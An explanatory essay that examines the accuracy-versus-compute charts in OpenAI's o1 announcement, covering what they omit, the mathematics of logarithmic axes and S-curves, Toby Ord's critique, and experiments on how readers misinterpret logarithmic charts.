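# The compute charts in OpenAI's o1 announcement and what they showed

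## What did OpenAI publish, and what do the two charts show?

OpenAI o1 is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced on 12 September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, which means that it writes out a long stretch of working before it gives an answer. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), included a pair of small charts. The left one plots the model's accuracy on a mathematics exam against the computation ("compute", in the field's usage) that went into training it. The right one plots accuracy against the compute that went into answering the questions. In both, the dots climb steadily from left to right. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, predicted that month in *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* that the figure would be a landmark in the history of AI. By November 2025 it was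 "this famous chart" to the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*

### The model and the exam

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most of its knowledge comes from pre-training, a long and expensive stage in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. o1 went through pre-training like earlier models, and OpenAI then added a large amount of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. OpenAI did not publish how it set the rewards. A day after the announcement, ARC Prize, an organisation that runs a competition built on reasoning puzzles, guessed in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that the rewards for mathematics and code came from checking answers automatically.

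Reinforcement learning shapes o1's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and drop approaches that were failing. ChatGPT showed users only a summary of the chain of thought.

Every token takes compute to generate, so a longer chain of thought uses more compute. OpenAI could therefore vary both train-time and test-time compute. Train-time compute, as the announcement uses the term, is the compute used for reinforcement learning, which is done once. Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is used to answer questions after training has ended and is needed again for every question.

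The exam is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-problem test for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States. Each answer is a whole number, so marking needs no judgement. OpenAI chose it because recent models scored too high on two older mathematics benchmarks for the results to distinguish between them. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved an average of 1.8 problems out of 15, and o1 solved 11.1.

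The charts measure accuracy as pass@1, the share of problems a model gets right with one attempt at each, usually averaged over many runs. Higher figures also circulated for o1, which reached 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. The companion post for general readers, OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), gave 83% for the new model and 13% for GPT-4o without mentioning 64 attempts. Those numbers match the majority-vote scores in the research post's appendix, where o1's single-attempt score is 74.4%.

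### The two panels

Moving a given distance along a logarithmic axis multiplies the value by the same factor each time, rather than adding the same amount as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100.

The left panel plots o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against train-time compute, and the right panel plots it against test-time compute. OpenAI marked both horizontal axes "log scale". Ord reads the dots in the left panel as rising from about 33% to about 66%, or from 5 problems in 15 to 10, and those in the right panel as rising from roughly 20% to 80%, or from 3 problems in 15 to 12. He finds that each panel covers almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute and that the dots in each lie on a fairly straight line, with the left line half as steep as the right.

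The horizontal axes have no numbers, but readers can still work out the hundredfold span from the tick marks. On a logarithmic axis, these marks get closer together toward each power of ten and then spread out again. Readers can therefore count the tenfold steps, which gives them ratios of compute but not absolute amounts.

OpenAI captioned the charts "o1 performance smoothly improves with both train-time and test-time compute". The text above them says that performance improves "consistently". OpenAI gave no formula or slope, and did not predict how far either trend would continue. It said that the constraints on scaling this approach "differ substantially from those of LLM pretraining" and that it was still investigating them, but it did not name them.

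In that remark, OpenAI claimed only that the limits were different from those of pre-training, so they might be further off or nearer. Readers could easily have taken it as a promise of a way around the difficulties that pre-training had run into since GPT-4, which Ord recounts in *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025).

### What the charts leave out

The most obvious omission is the amount of compute. Neither compute axis has a unit, so the quantity might be arithmetic operations, processor hours or tokens. Readers can't tell from the figure how much compute the reinforcement learning used relative to pre-training, or how much an answer at the right-hand edge took. The next day, ARC Prize noted that efficiency figures were missing and that OpenAI had fixed one point along the test-time range for its customers without disclosing which. OpenAI's *OpenAI o1-mini* (2024),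 a separate post published the same day as the o1 announcement, plots AIME scores against inference cost, but gives the cost only as a percentage.

Because the scale is missing, readers also can't tell where the left panel begins. Its lowest dot is at about 33%, far above GPT-4o's score. If o1 started from a model about as capable as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has not confirmed, a good deal of training had already happened before the first dot.

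OpenAI did not say which model produced each dot. The phrase "during training" suggests that the dots are checkpoints, saved copies of one model taken over a single training run, but they could also come from separate runs, each planned for its own budget. Checkpoints would show how one model improved as it trained. Separate runs would give a better idea of how good a model a given budget can produce, which a developer wants to know before spending more.

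Customers could use two models that day, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. The full o1 followed in December. Interconnects tried to place o1-preview on the charts by its AIME score, 44.6%, and concluded that it was a substantially scaled-down version of o1. By Ord's readings, that score corresponds to about one-fifteenth of the top dot's compute on the test-time chart, or about one-twentieth on the training chart. o1-preview may have had less training than o1, less time to think, or both, and the charts don't show which.

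How OpenAI made the model think for shorter or longer is also unknown. Lambert's first guess was that o1 generated several candidates for each step of its reasoning and rated them, and that OpenAI varied the number of candidates in its own tests. By December, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he was exploring a simpler picture in which o1 just writes one long chain of thought. That left him with two ways to produce the right panel:

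- OpenAI had a control over thinking time, for instance an instruction telling the model how long it could write.
- OpenAI had no control. It ran the model many times on every problem, sorted the answers into bins by the number of tokens each happened to use, and plotted the accuracy of each bin.

If OpenAI used a control to set how long the model thought, the right panel shows how much extra thinking improved accuracy. If it instead grouped answers by length, the panel shows only that longer answers were right more often, which something other than length might explain. The announcement mentions a "maximal test-time compute setting", which favours the first possibility. Three months later, *OpenAI o1 and new tools for developers* (2024) introduced such a control for developers, a parameter called "reasoning_effort". Neither fact establishes how OpenAI produced the dots in September.

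The left panel is also hard to interpret because OpenAI did not state how much thinking it allowed at each dot. If the limit was the same throughout, the panel isolates the effect of training. But Ord argues that reinforcement learning also enables a model to make productive use of much longer chains of thought. If o1 could write without limit, the later dots may reflect more test-time compute as well as more training, and the panel would then overstate the gains from training alone.

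OpenAI did not report how many attempts it averaged for each dot, and it drew no error bars, so the charts don't show how noisy the results are. It must have averaged more than one attempt per problem for the headline score of 74.4%, because the two 2024 AIME papers have 30 problems between them, and a single attempt at each can yield 73.3% or 76.7% but nothing in between. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score on a single pass has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and averaging 64 passes reduces that to just over one. The regularity of the dots suggests that OpenAI averaged attempts for them too, but 30 problems are still a narrow sample of mathematics.

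OpenAI drew the curves only for AIME. The announcement also reports o1's scores on science questions, coding contests and many academic subjects, but it doesn't plot them against compute. Fourteen months later, Ord knew of no training curve from OpenAI on any other benchmark.

### The top dot and the reported score

The charts can be checked against a score in the same announcement. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, and said it used the maximal test-time compute setting for its evaluations unless it specified otherwise. If the right panel shows the same model on the same exam papers, its last dot should be at about 74%, but Ord reads it as roughly 80%. The left panel's last dot, at about 66%, differs more from the reported score, falling about 8 points below it.

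OpenAI may have tested the checkpoints in the left-hand panel with less thinking, which would explain the mismatch. If both panels end with the same model, a score of 66% corresponds to about a third of the maximum test-time compute on the right-hand line. If the left-hand panel instead ends with an earlier checkpoint, that would explain it just as well.

The mismatch in the right-hand chart is harder to explain. Some of it may come from misreading a small image, since Ord gives round figures and calls them rough. The chart might also use a different checkpoint, exam papers from a different year, or more thinking than the "maximal" setting of the main evaluation.

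OpenAI's AIME figures also differ slightly from one place to another. The announcement gives GPT-4o's average as 12% in the text and its pass@1 as 9.3% in the appendix. o1-preview's score was 44.6% in September and 42.0% in OpenAI's December post. That post reports 79.2% for a newer version of o1, close to the top dot, but OpenAI produced that version three months after the chart. A gap of five or six points is too small to show that either number is wrong, and OpenAI has not published enough to reconcile them.

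### The version of February 2025

OpenAI printed the charts again in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). This version, which Ord reproduces, adds major tick marks and relative numbers to the horizontal axes, confirming that both span a factor of one hundred.

The new caption is also a little more exact. OpenAI attributes the gains to "additional RL training" instead of "train-time compute", the term in the 2024 caption, which supports reading the left-hand axis as reinforcement learning alone, without pre-training. In the brief accompanying text, OpenAI reported that while developing and evaluating o1, it had found that more of either kind of compute consistently improved performance. It considered both important for getting beyond what conventional pre-training achieves.

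The paper still does not explain how OpenAI made the measurements. It omits the checkpoints, the method of varying thinking time, the thinking allowance in the left panel, the number of attempts and any error bars. It also describes o1 as trained to write and run code in a secure environment, but neither publication specifies whether the model could do so during the exam. The new numbers on the axes are multiples of an undisclosed starting amount, so they cannot be converted into operations, hours or dollars.

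## What does a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis mean?

OpenAI has not published absolute amounts of compute, but a slope on a logarithmic axis depends only on ratios, and both versions of the chart give those. A straight line on such an axis has the equation

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is compute as a multiple of the amount at the left edge of the chart. At that edge C is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so a is the accuracy there. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 to the logarithm, so b is the number of percentage points gained per tenfold. Solving for compute gives

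C = 10^((accuracy − a) / b)

Accuracy is now in the exponent, so each additional point of accuracy requires 10^(1/b) times as much compute, whether the model goes from 20% to 21% or from 79% to 80%. "Logarithmic returns" and "exponential costs" both describe this relation, the first as accuracy gained from compute and the second as compute needed for accuracy.

Ord called this sort of plot a "log-x chart" in his Forethought essay because the technical terms, "linear-log" and "log-linear", are easy to mix up. On a log-x chart, a straight line means that each time compute is multiplied by a given factor, the result rises by the same amount. Logarithmic axes are more often vertical, as in the usual plot of Moore's law, where a straight line means that the number of transistors on a chip keeps multiplying.

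### The right-hand panel in numbers

Ord reads the test-time panel as rising from 20% to 80% over two tenfold increases in compute, so b is 30 points per tenfold increase. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3, so each doubling adds about 9 points. Each extra point takes 10^(1/30), or about 1.08, times as much compute, an increase of 8%. He reads the training panel as rising from 33% to 66%, which gives 16.5 points per tenfold increase, about 5 points per doubling, and 15% more compute for each extra point.

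| Test-time compute (left edge = 1) | Accuracy on the line | Problems solved out of 15 | Compute added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 3 | – |
| 3.2 | 35% | 5.25 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 32 | 65% | 9.75 | 22 |
| 100 | 80% | 12 | 68 |

Each row is 15 points higher than the one before and takes about 3.2 times as much compute. The last 15 points take more than twice as much additional compute as the first 45 combined.

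On an ordinary horizontal axis running from 1 to 100, the same five points form a curve that rises steeply at the left, bends sharply and then flattens. Accuracy reaches 50%, half of the total gain, only 9% of the way across the axis, and the final 15 points take up 69% of the width. The slope is 13 points per unit of compute at the left edge and 0.13 at the right. The two plots contain identical information, but readers may not have taken the same message from OpenAI's version as they would have from this one.

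A log-x chart makes it easy to compare two systems. If a new method gets the same results with a constant factor less compute, the whole line shifts to the left and keeps its slope. Cutting compute by a factor of 3.2 would move o1's line by half of a tenfold step, which adds 15 points at any given amount of compute, but the next 15 points would still require 3.2 times more compute. Forethought's essay therefore rates a steeper slope or a higher plateau above a shift to the left. Ord's example of a steeper slope is alpha-beta pruning, which older game-playing programs used to skip moves that could not affect their choice. It halves the exponent in the amount of compute required, which doubles the slope on a log-x chart. With twice the slope, o1 would have gone from 20% to 80% with a tenfold increase in compute instead of a hundredfold one.

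### Why the line has to bend

At 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, the line reaches 100% at 464 times the compute of the left edge, which is only 4.6 times the compute of the last dot. It reaches 0% at about a fifth of the compute of the first dot. Accuracy can't go past either limit, so the true curve has to flatten at both ends. Ord presumes that OpenAI's dots are the central part of such an S-curve.

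A convenient formula for an S-curve uses odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. If p is accuracy written as a fraction, the odds are p/(1 − p): 0.25 at 20% accuracy, 1 at 50%, 4 at 80%, and growing without limit as p approaches 100%. Suppose that the odds grow as a power of compute:

p / (1 − p) = (C / C₅₀)^k

C₅₀ is the compute at which the model gets half the problems right, and k is the odds exponent, which sets how steep the curve is. p stays below 1 however large C becomes.

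Ord's two end readings determine k and C₅₀. The odds rise from 0.25 to 4, a factor of 16, while compute rises by a factor of 100, so k is log₁₀(16) / log₁₀(100), or 1.204 / 2, which is about 0.60. C₅₀ is 10 times the compute at the left edge. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds by 4, and each doubling by about 1.5. The training panel's 33% and 66% give a k of about 0.30, half as large.

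Between the first and last dots, this curve and the straight line never differ by more than 1.7 points. At 3.2 times the starting compute, the line gives 35% and the S-curve 33.3%; at 32 times, they give 65% and 66.7%. They stay close because the slope of the S-curve is proportional to p(1 − p), which changes slowly in the middle, from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.21 at 30% or 70%. Reading a small image by eye can easily introduce an error of 1.7 points, and sampling noise adds to that. A few dots between 20% and 80% therefore can't show which formula is right.

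The two formulas diverge quickly outside that range. At ten times the compute at the right edge, the line gives 110%, which is impossible, while the S-curve gives 94%. At a hundred times the compute, the S-curve gives 98.5%.

The odds formula is one of several that produce an S-curve. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) uses another, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as a power of training compute. That formula, fitted to o1's two end readings, gives 55% in the middle of the panel instead of 50%. A best fit to all the dots would spread out the discrepancy and make it even smaller. At ten times the compute of the right edge, the formula gives 92%, close to the odds formula's 94%.

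Both formulas assume that enough compute would eventually bring the score to 100%, but a method can stop improving well before that. Researchers who fit curves to real training runs often treat the ceiling, the highest score the method can reach, as a third unknown, as *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) does. o1's dots show no sign of levelling off, so they provide very little evidence of where its ceiling is.

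Telling a line from an S-curve requires a wider range of measurements. *EdgeBench* (2026) provides one, though its horizontal axis is working time rather than compute. It tracks the scores of five models that learn from their surroundings as they work on 134 tasks, in a main window of 12 hours. Over the full window, a straight line in the logarithm of time fits substantially worse than any of the S-curves tried, and the S-curve based on odds fits best. Here too, the fit improves as more tasks go into the average.

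### Charts with both axes logarithmic

The best-known scaling laws for language models come from charts in which the vertical axis is logarithmic as well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and tested how well they predicted text held back from training. Their measure was loss, the average of −log(probability), where the probability is the one that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would score zero. When they divided the compute in the best way between model size and training, they found

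loss = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C_c is a constant from the fit. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(loss) = 0.050 × log(C_c) − 0.050 × log(C)

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. That is the standard sign of a power law, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains. Equal multiplications of compute now cut the loss by equal percentages, where on the o1 charts they add equal numbers of points.

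A tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.050), or 2²⁰, times the compute, which is about a million. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), also by Ord, finds the same ratio on the 2020 graph, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises by a factor of a million. Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. He then redraws the law with compute on a linear vertical axis, and the curve rises extremely steeply.

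Computer scientists usually treat a problem as manageable if the compute it needs grows as a fixed power of its size, and as hopeless if that compute grows exponentially. By that rule, the 2020 law is better than o1's line. But the rule describes what happens as a problem grows without limit, and exam accuracy can't exceed 100%. Ord also points out that the powers computer scientists meet are rarely above 3. If o1's line ran straight from 0% to 100%, covering that range would take about 2,150 times the compute. Under the 2020 law, the same increase would cut the loss by less than a third.

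Over a range as short as OpenAI's, even a power law and a logarithmic one are hard to tell apart by eye. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1 to 0.794. Halfway along a logarithmic compute axis, the power law gives a loss of 0.891, and a straight line between the ends gives 0.897. Kaplan and colleagues could identify a power law because their trends covered more than a millionfold range and because they published the units and the fitted formula.

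Power laws have limits of their own. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their data but wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly, so later versions add a floor:

loss = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this as the basic scaling law and treats it as a local description of experiments, with slopes that can differ between regimes. The floor is also relevant to one of Ord's criticisms. He noticed that the compute curve in the 2022 "Chinchilla" study, DeepMind's revision of the scaling laws, is not quite straight on logarithmic axes, and concluded that returns are even worse than a power law. That is true of total loss, but a floor produces such a bend even when the loss above it falls as a power law.

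Halving only the loss above the floor takes far less compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses the Chinchilla results to put the required increase at roughly 90-fold. The millionfold figure comes from a different experiment, but it is larger mostly because it includes the floor, the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove.

None of these exponents can be compared directly with o1's slopes. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss measures the model after pre-training and does not depend on reinforcement learning. A compute exponent also does not determine the pace of progress, because developers change their methods as well as their budgets. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen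 about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

### The choice of vertical measure

The same dots can show steady, slowing or accelerating returns, depending on what goes up the side of the chart. The straight line through the test-time panel gives these figures:

| Measure | Left edge | 10 times the compute | 100 times the compute | First tenfold | Second tenfold |
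|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20% | 50% | 80% | +30 points (2.5 times) | +30 points (1.6 times) |
| Error rate | 80% | 50% | 20% | down by 38% | down by 60% |
| Odds | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 4 times | 4 times |

Both tenfold increases in compute add the same number of percentage points to accuracy. The second multiplies the number of problems solved by a smaller factor than the first but eliminates a larger fraction of the remaining mistakes, so returns appear to slow by the first measure and speed up by the other.

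The difference grows at high accuracy. On the S-curve, the third tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 80% to 94%, less than half the gain in percentage points from the second. It also removes about 70% of the remaining errors, a larger share than either earlier increase did. When accuracy is high, the error rate is close to 1 divided by the odds of a correct answer, so it falls as the 0.60 power of compute. Halving the error rate takes about 3.2 times as much compute, and cutting it to a tenth takes about 46 times as much. These figures assume that o1's accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows, which the dots on the chart can't establish.

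Fogelson and colleagues derive a much larger requirement for training compute. They assume that an answer consists of many tokens, that the model gets each one right or wrong independently, and that a single wrong token makes the answer wrong. Accuracy is then an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. When errors are rare, the error rate is about the loss above the floor times the number of tokens, so halving the errors means halving that loss, which takes the 90-fold increase in compute. The derivation explains well why exam scores tend to follow S-curves. It suits a reasoning model less well, since OpenAI says that o1 learned to catch its own mistakes, and a wrong token that the model later corrects doesn't make the answer wrong.

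The same error rate can also be converted into a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of task a model can finish. If every step of a task must succeed, a model that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that is 99.5% reliable has an even chance of finishing 138. This improvement appears as half a percentage point on a chart of accuracy per step and as a doubling on a chart of task length. Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice of measure with two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work every few hours and wants it to be right, so better models matter less and less to her as accuracy nears 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can finish within some tolerance for error, so he keeps benefiting as models improve.

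Games have long been measured by both win rates and ratings. Chess's Elo ratings put the odds of winning on a logarithmic scale, where a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. In experiments with programs trained on board games such as Hex, Elo rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. This is the same odds formula, applied to beating an opponent instead of answering exam questions. A rating can keep rising as the win rate against a fixed opponent levels off at 100%. An odds exponent of 0.60 is equivalent to a gain of about 240 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute.

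Odds respect the limits at 0% and 100%, which makes them the fairest of these measures for comparing slopes at different heights, but the slope still depends on the exam as well as the model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a model's score as a function of the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a slope that is specific to the benchmark and reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. If all 15 AIME problems were equally hard, an improving model would start to solve them at about the same time, and the curve would be steep. The real problems range from fairly easy to very hard, which spreads the gains over a wider range of compute. The exponent of 0.60 therefore depends partly on AIME, and the same model with the same thinking time could have a different exponent on another test.

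## Did the logarithmic axis hide the costs?

In January 2025 Ord argued that many people were getting excited about results like OpenAI's because they misread the charts. He made the case in two essays, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* and, eight days later, Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*. Put together, the argument has five steps:

1. A logarithmic vertical axis, as on the usual chart of Moore's law, makes growth look slower than it is.
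2. A logarithmic horizontal axis does the opposite and makes diminishing returns look like steady progress.
3. OpenAI's dots form straight lines on charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis, so the compute required rises exponentially with accuracy.
4. By the usual rule in computer science, exponentially rising costs suggest that a problem, or at least the current approach to it, is intractable. They are also typical of brute force, which means trying one candidate solution after another.
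5. OpenAI gave no amounts of compute and drew no other method on the charts, so readers can't tell how far o1 improves on brute force.

Ord concludes that the charts look like healthy progress but are weak evidence of it. He doesn't conclude that o1 uses brute force, because more refined methods can also need exponentially more compute. He guesses that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop.

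The third step is arithmetic. The second is harder to assess because it depends on how people read the chart. A logarithmic axis overstates returns only for readers who take equal distances to mean equal amounts of compute.

The fourth step is the weakest. The rule describes how computation grows with the size of a problem, such as the number of stops on a delivery route, but a percentage on an exam doesn't measure problem size. The slope also depends partly on how widely the exam's problems vary in difficulty. If the work any solver must do rises exponentially from the easiest problem to the hardest, the exponential growth in computation comes from the exam as much as from the model.

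### How people read the charts

A day after the launch, ARC Prize correctly described the relationship in the charts, writing that "with exponentially increasing compute, accuracy goes up linearly". It also saw merit in plotting accuracy against compute, because once a model's thinking time can vary, a single benchmark score means little without the compute used to achieve it.

Other writers misdescribed the relationship between compute and accuracy. Todd (2025), in *Teaching AI to reason*, an introduction for general readers on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that o1 could think 100 times longer than normal and get "linear increases in accuracy". A reader could easily take this to mean that accuracy grows in proportion to thinking time. On OpenAI's chart, thinking 100 times longer gives two equal gains, one for each tenfold increase. One commenter asked whether the gains weren't logarithmic,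 given the axis, and another agreed that "linear" was a misreading. Todd accepted the point, but replied that linear gains in accuracy need "logarithmic increases of compute", when the increases needed are exponential. He evidently understood the relationship despite the wording, because he went on to compare it to the scaling law for pre-training.

People can misread a logarithmic relationship even without a chart. That same month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. In *OpenAI CEO* (Clark, 2025), a mailing-list thread, Clark took this to mean that a small increase in computer power leads to a big increase in intelligence. Another member replied that the logarithm is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than its input.

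The tick marks also confused a reader in an online discussion of the o1 charts, who wondered whether OpenAI had spaced them unevenly to draw a straight line and thought it looked like a way to exaggerate the slope. The reader had mistaken each small mark for a full tenfold step, and withdrew the question after learning that the spacing was standard.

Some people made the opposite mistake. A reader commenting on the newsletter Obsolete complained that OpenAI's charts purported to show linear growth when an ordinary axis would reveal "massive plateauing", and wondered whether researchers who draw such charts were misleading people on purpose or just incompetent. OpenAI claimed that growth was smooth, not that it was linear, and the data don't show a plateau. An ordinary axis makes it obvious that returns diminish, but it can also make them seem to stop. If a quantity rises with the logarithm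 of compute, its curve has the same shape on an ordinary axis over any hundredfold range. The bend that appears between 1 and 100 would appear again between 100 and 10,000, at the same place on the page, even though each tenfold increase in compute still adds as much as the last.

These are anecdotes, and Ord gives no count of the misreadings he saw. Experiments give a better idea of how common such mistakes are.

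### Experiments with logarithmic axes

Even scientists who use logarithmic axes find them hard to read. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018), in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America and received 988 responses, 623 of them complete. They randomly varied whether a graph had two ordinary axes or two logarithmic ones. By their overall measure, 93% of respondents interpreted the ordinary graphs correctly, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones. The gap was far wider on some questions, for example 86% compared with 9%.

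One question was about how steeply rabbit and chipmunk populations changed with distance. With ordinary axes, most people saw that one population changed faster at short distances and the other at long distances. With logarithmic axes, most thought the rabbit population always changed less steeply, which suggests that they judged steepness by how the graph looked.

Menge's account of the project, *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation!*, adds that respondents' confidence with logarithms was unrelated to their understanding. Age, gender and career stage made no difference either. A journal rejected an earlier version of the paper partly because a referee had misread its axes, taking 1 to 100 metres for 10¹ to 10¹⁰⁰ metres.

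Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) tested how well the general public reads logarithmic charts in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed about 2,000 US residents the country's cumulative COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April, with half of them, chosen at random, seeing an ordinary vertical axis and the rest a logarithmic one. They then asked in which of two successive six-day periods deaths had increased more. Their summary for a London School of Economics blog, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), reports that 84% of those who saw the ordinary axis answered correctly, compared with 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one. Guessing would give 50%, so the logarithmic chart pushed people towards the wrong answer. On a similar question about an invented disease, the paper's regression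 results imply that 92% of the ordinary-axis group and 10% of the logarithmic group were right. The two groups were about equally confident.

The evidence that the axis also changes opinions is much weaker. Romano and colleagues report effects on worry and on support for several policies, but none is significant at the usual 5% level in the plain comparison between the two groups. The effects become significant only after the researchers adjust for other variables, and the chart itself could have influenced some of those, such as the answers to the comprehension questions. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases* (Sevi and colleagues, 2020) tested 2,500 Canadians and found that the axis made no difference to their support for confinement. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (Ryan and Evers, 2020) did find less support for intervention among people who saw logarithmic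 charts, an effect that education reduced but did not eliminate.

Logarithmic axes help with some questions. A commenter on the blog post objected that the comprehension questions all asked about changes over a week, which suits an ordinary axis, and Romano and colleagues replied that they couldn't rule out a different result with different questions. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), a logarithmic axis helped people anticipate exponential growth, because they only had to extend a straight line. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) found neither scale better overall. People with the ordinary axis answered about 90% of the descriptive questions correctly, but around 40% of these people made mistakes when comparing how two curves would grow. People with the logarithmic axis did well on questions about future growth but misread the small tick marks as evenly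 spaced amounts.

None of these experiments tested a chart like OpenAI's. The COVID-19 charts had a logarithmic vertical axis. Menge and colleagues used two logarithmic axes and left out graphs with only one, to keep the number of conditions small. Their percentages therefore don't show how many people misread the o1 charts, but the type of mistake is probably the same. In both studies, people seem to have read the slope of the line as the actual rate of change. This makes accelerating growth look mild when the vertical axis is logarithmic, and would make diminishing returns look constant when the horizontal axis is, as Ord says.

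How well the logarithmic axis in OpenAI's charts serves readers also depends on their question. They can extend the line to estimate what the next tenfold increase in compute might bring, but to see whether an extra hour of computing helps as much at the right edge as at the left, they first have to convert the axis back to a linear scale.

### Reasons to use the axis anyway

OpenAI labelled both axes "log scale", so it did not conceal the choice. But *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures*, a guide for scientists, warns that a chart can still mislead the eye when its title, labels and ticks state exactly what it displays. Perceptual Edge's *Logarithmic Confusion* advises using logarithmic scales only for people who have learned to think in logarithms. Technical training may not be enough, since *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites research in which third- and fourth-year engineering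 students had serious difficulty with such plots.

Another defense of OpenAI is that its chart format was ordinary to anyone who worked on scaling. Ord calls charts with a logarithmic horizontal axis rare in science and technology, which understates how familiar they are to researchers. Pharmacologists routinely plot a drug's effect against the logarithm of the dose, and get S-curves like the ones that AI researchers fit to benchmark scores. Menge and colleagues found at least one logarithmic axis, horizontal or vertical, in 22% of the papers that the journal *Ecology* published in 2015. In AI, Kaplan and colleagues had put compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis in 2020. Ord's own essay reproduces charts of the same type as OpenAI's from two other research teams, one plotting repeated attempts by language models and the other comparing AI systems with people.

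The wide range of compute is a weaker reason for using a logarithmic axis. A linear axis would crowd the lower dots together at the left, which would be awkward but workable. Kaplan and colleagues could not have used one, because their trends covered a far wider range.

A better reason for using a logarithmic axis is that compute has been growing exponentially. Forethought cites estimates by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in the field, that the compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and that better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, or by ten every 11 months. While such growth lasts, equal distances along a logarithmic axis correspond to equal periods of time, so a straight line means steady progress from year to year. Ord accepts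 this, writing that AI progress is impressive as a function of time even if not as a function of resources. But the estimates describe training, so they support a logarithmic axis better in OpenAI's left panel than in its right one, which shows thinking time, something a developer can multiply by 100 in an afternoon.

On balance, the logarithmic scale was a defensible choice, and it did not hide how fast the required compute grows, which ARC Prize worked out in a day. OpenAI's wording deserves more criticism. "Smoothly improves" and "consistently" are both true of a logarithmic curve, but a newcomer would not learn from them that each equal gain requires multiplying the compute. OpenAI could have explained this in another sentence in the caption. It could also have added a version with an ordinary axis, as Romano and colleagues recommend for any newspaper that keeps using logarithmic charts.

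### What a point of accuracy is worth

Exponential growth in compute is a bad sign only if the benefits don't grow to match, and the charts show benefits in exam points. If the value of o1's work were proportional to the number of problems it solved, Ord's pessimism would be fully justified. On the right-hand line, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the number solved from 3 to 12, so the average compute per correct answer rises 25-fold.

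Value may follow a different rule. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the value of the results by some factor g, then

value ∝ C^(log₁₀ g)

Suppose each tenfold increase in compute multiplies value by g. If g is 10, value grows in proportion to compute. If g is larger, returns increase, even if the exam score rises by the same few points each time. If g is 5, value grows as the 0.70 power of compute, and after two tenfold increases each unit of compute yields a quarter as much value as it did at the start.

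Ord used that last case in a May 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. If ten times the training brings only five times the revenue, and then the same happens again, he said, the economic engine behind AI might run out of steam, though he didn't predict that it would. He also recalled that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each taken about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He compared this to the difference between a £1 wine and a £70 wine, which one would hope to notice. People did notice the difference between these models, he said, although the standard measure of prediction error had hardly moved. He thought that capability as people experience it had scaled "really quite well".

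He had already conceded this in *The Scaling Paradox*, where he wrote that real-world impacts "may scale much better" than measures of AI quality. He added that financial returns could even grow faster than the resources, which would explain why a few companies were each investing as much as they could. This greatly weakens the fourth step of his argument, because a poor ratio of points to compute doesn't establish a poor return unless one knows what the points are worth.

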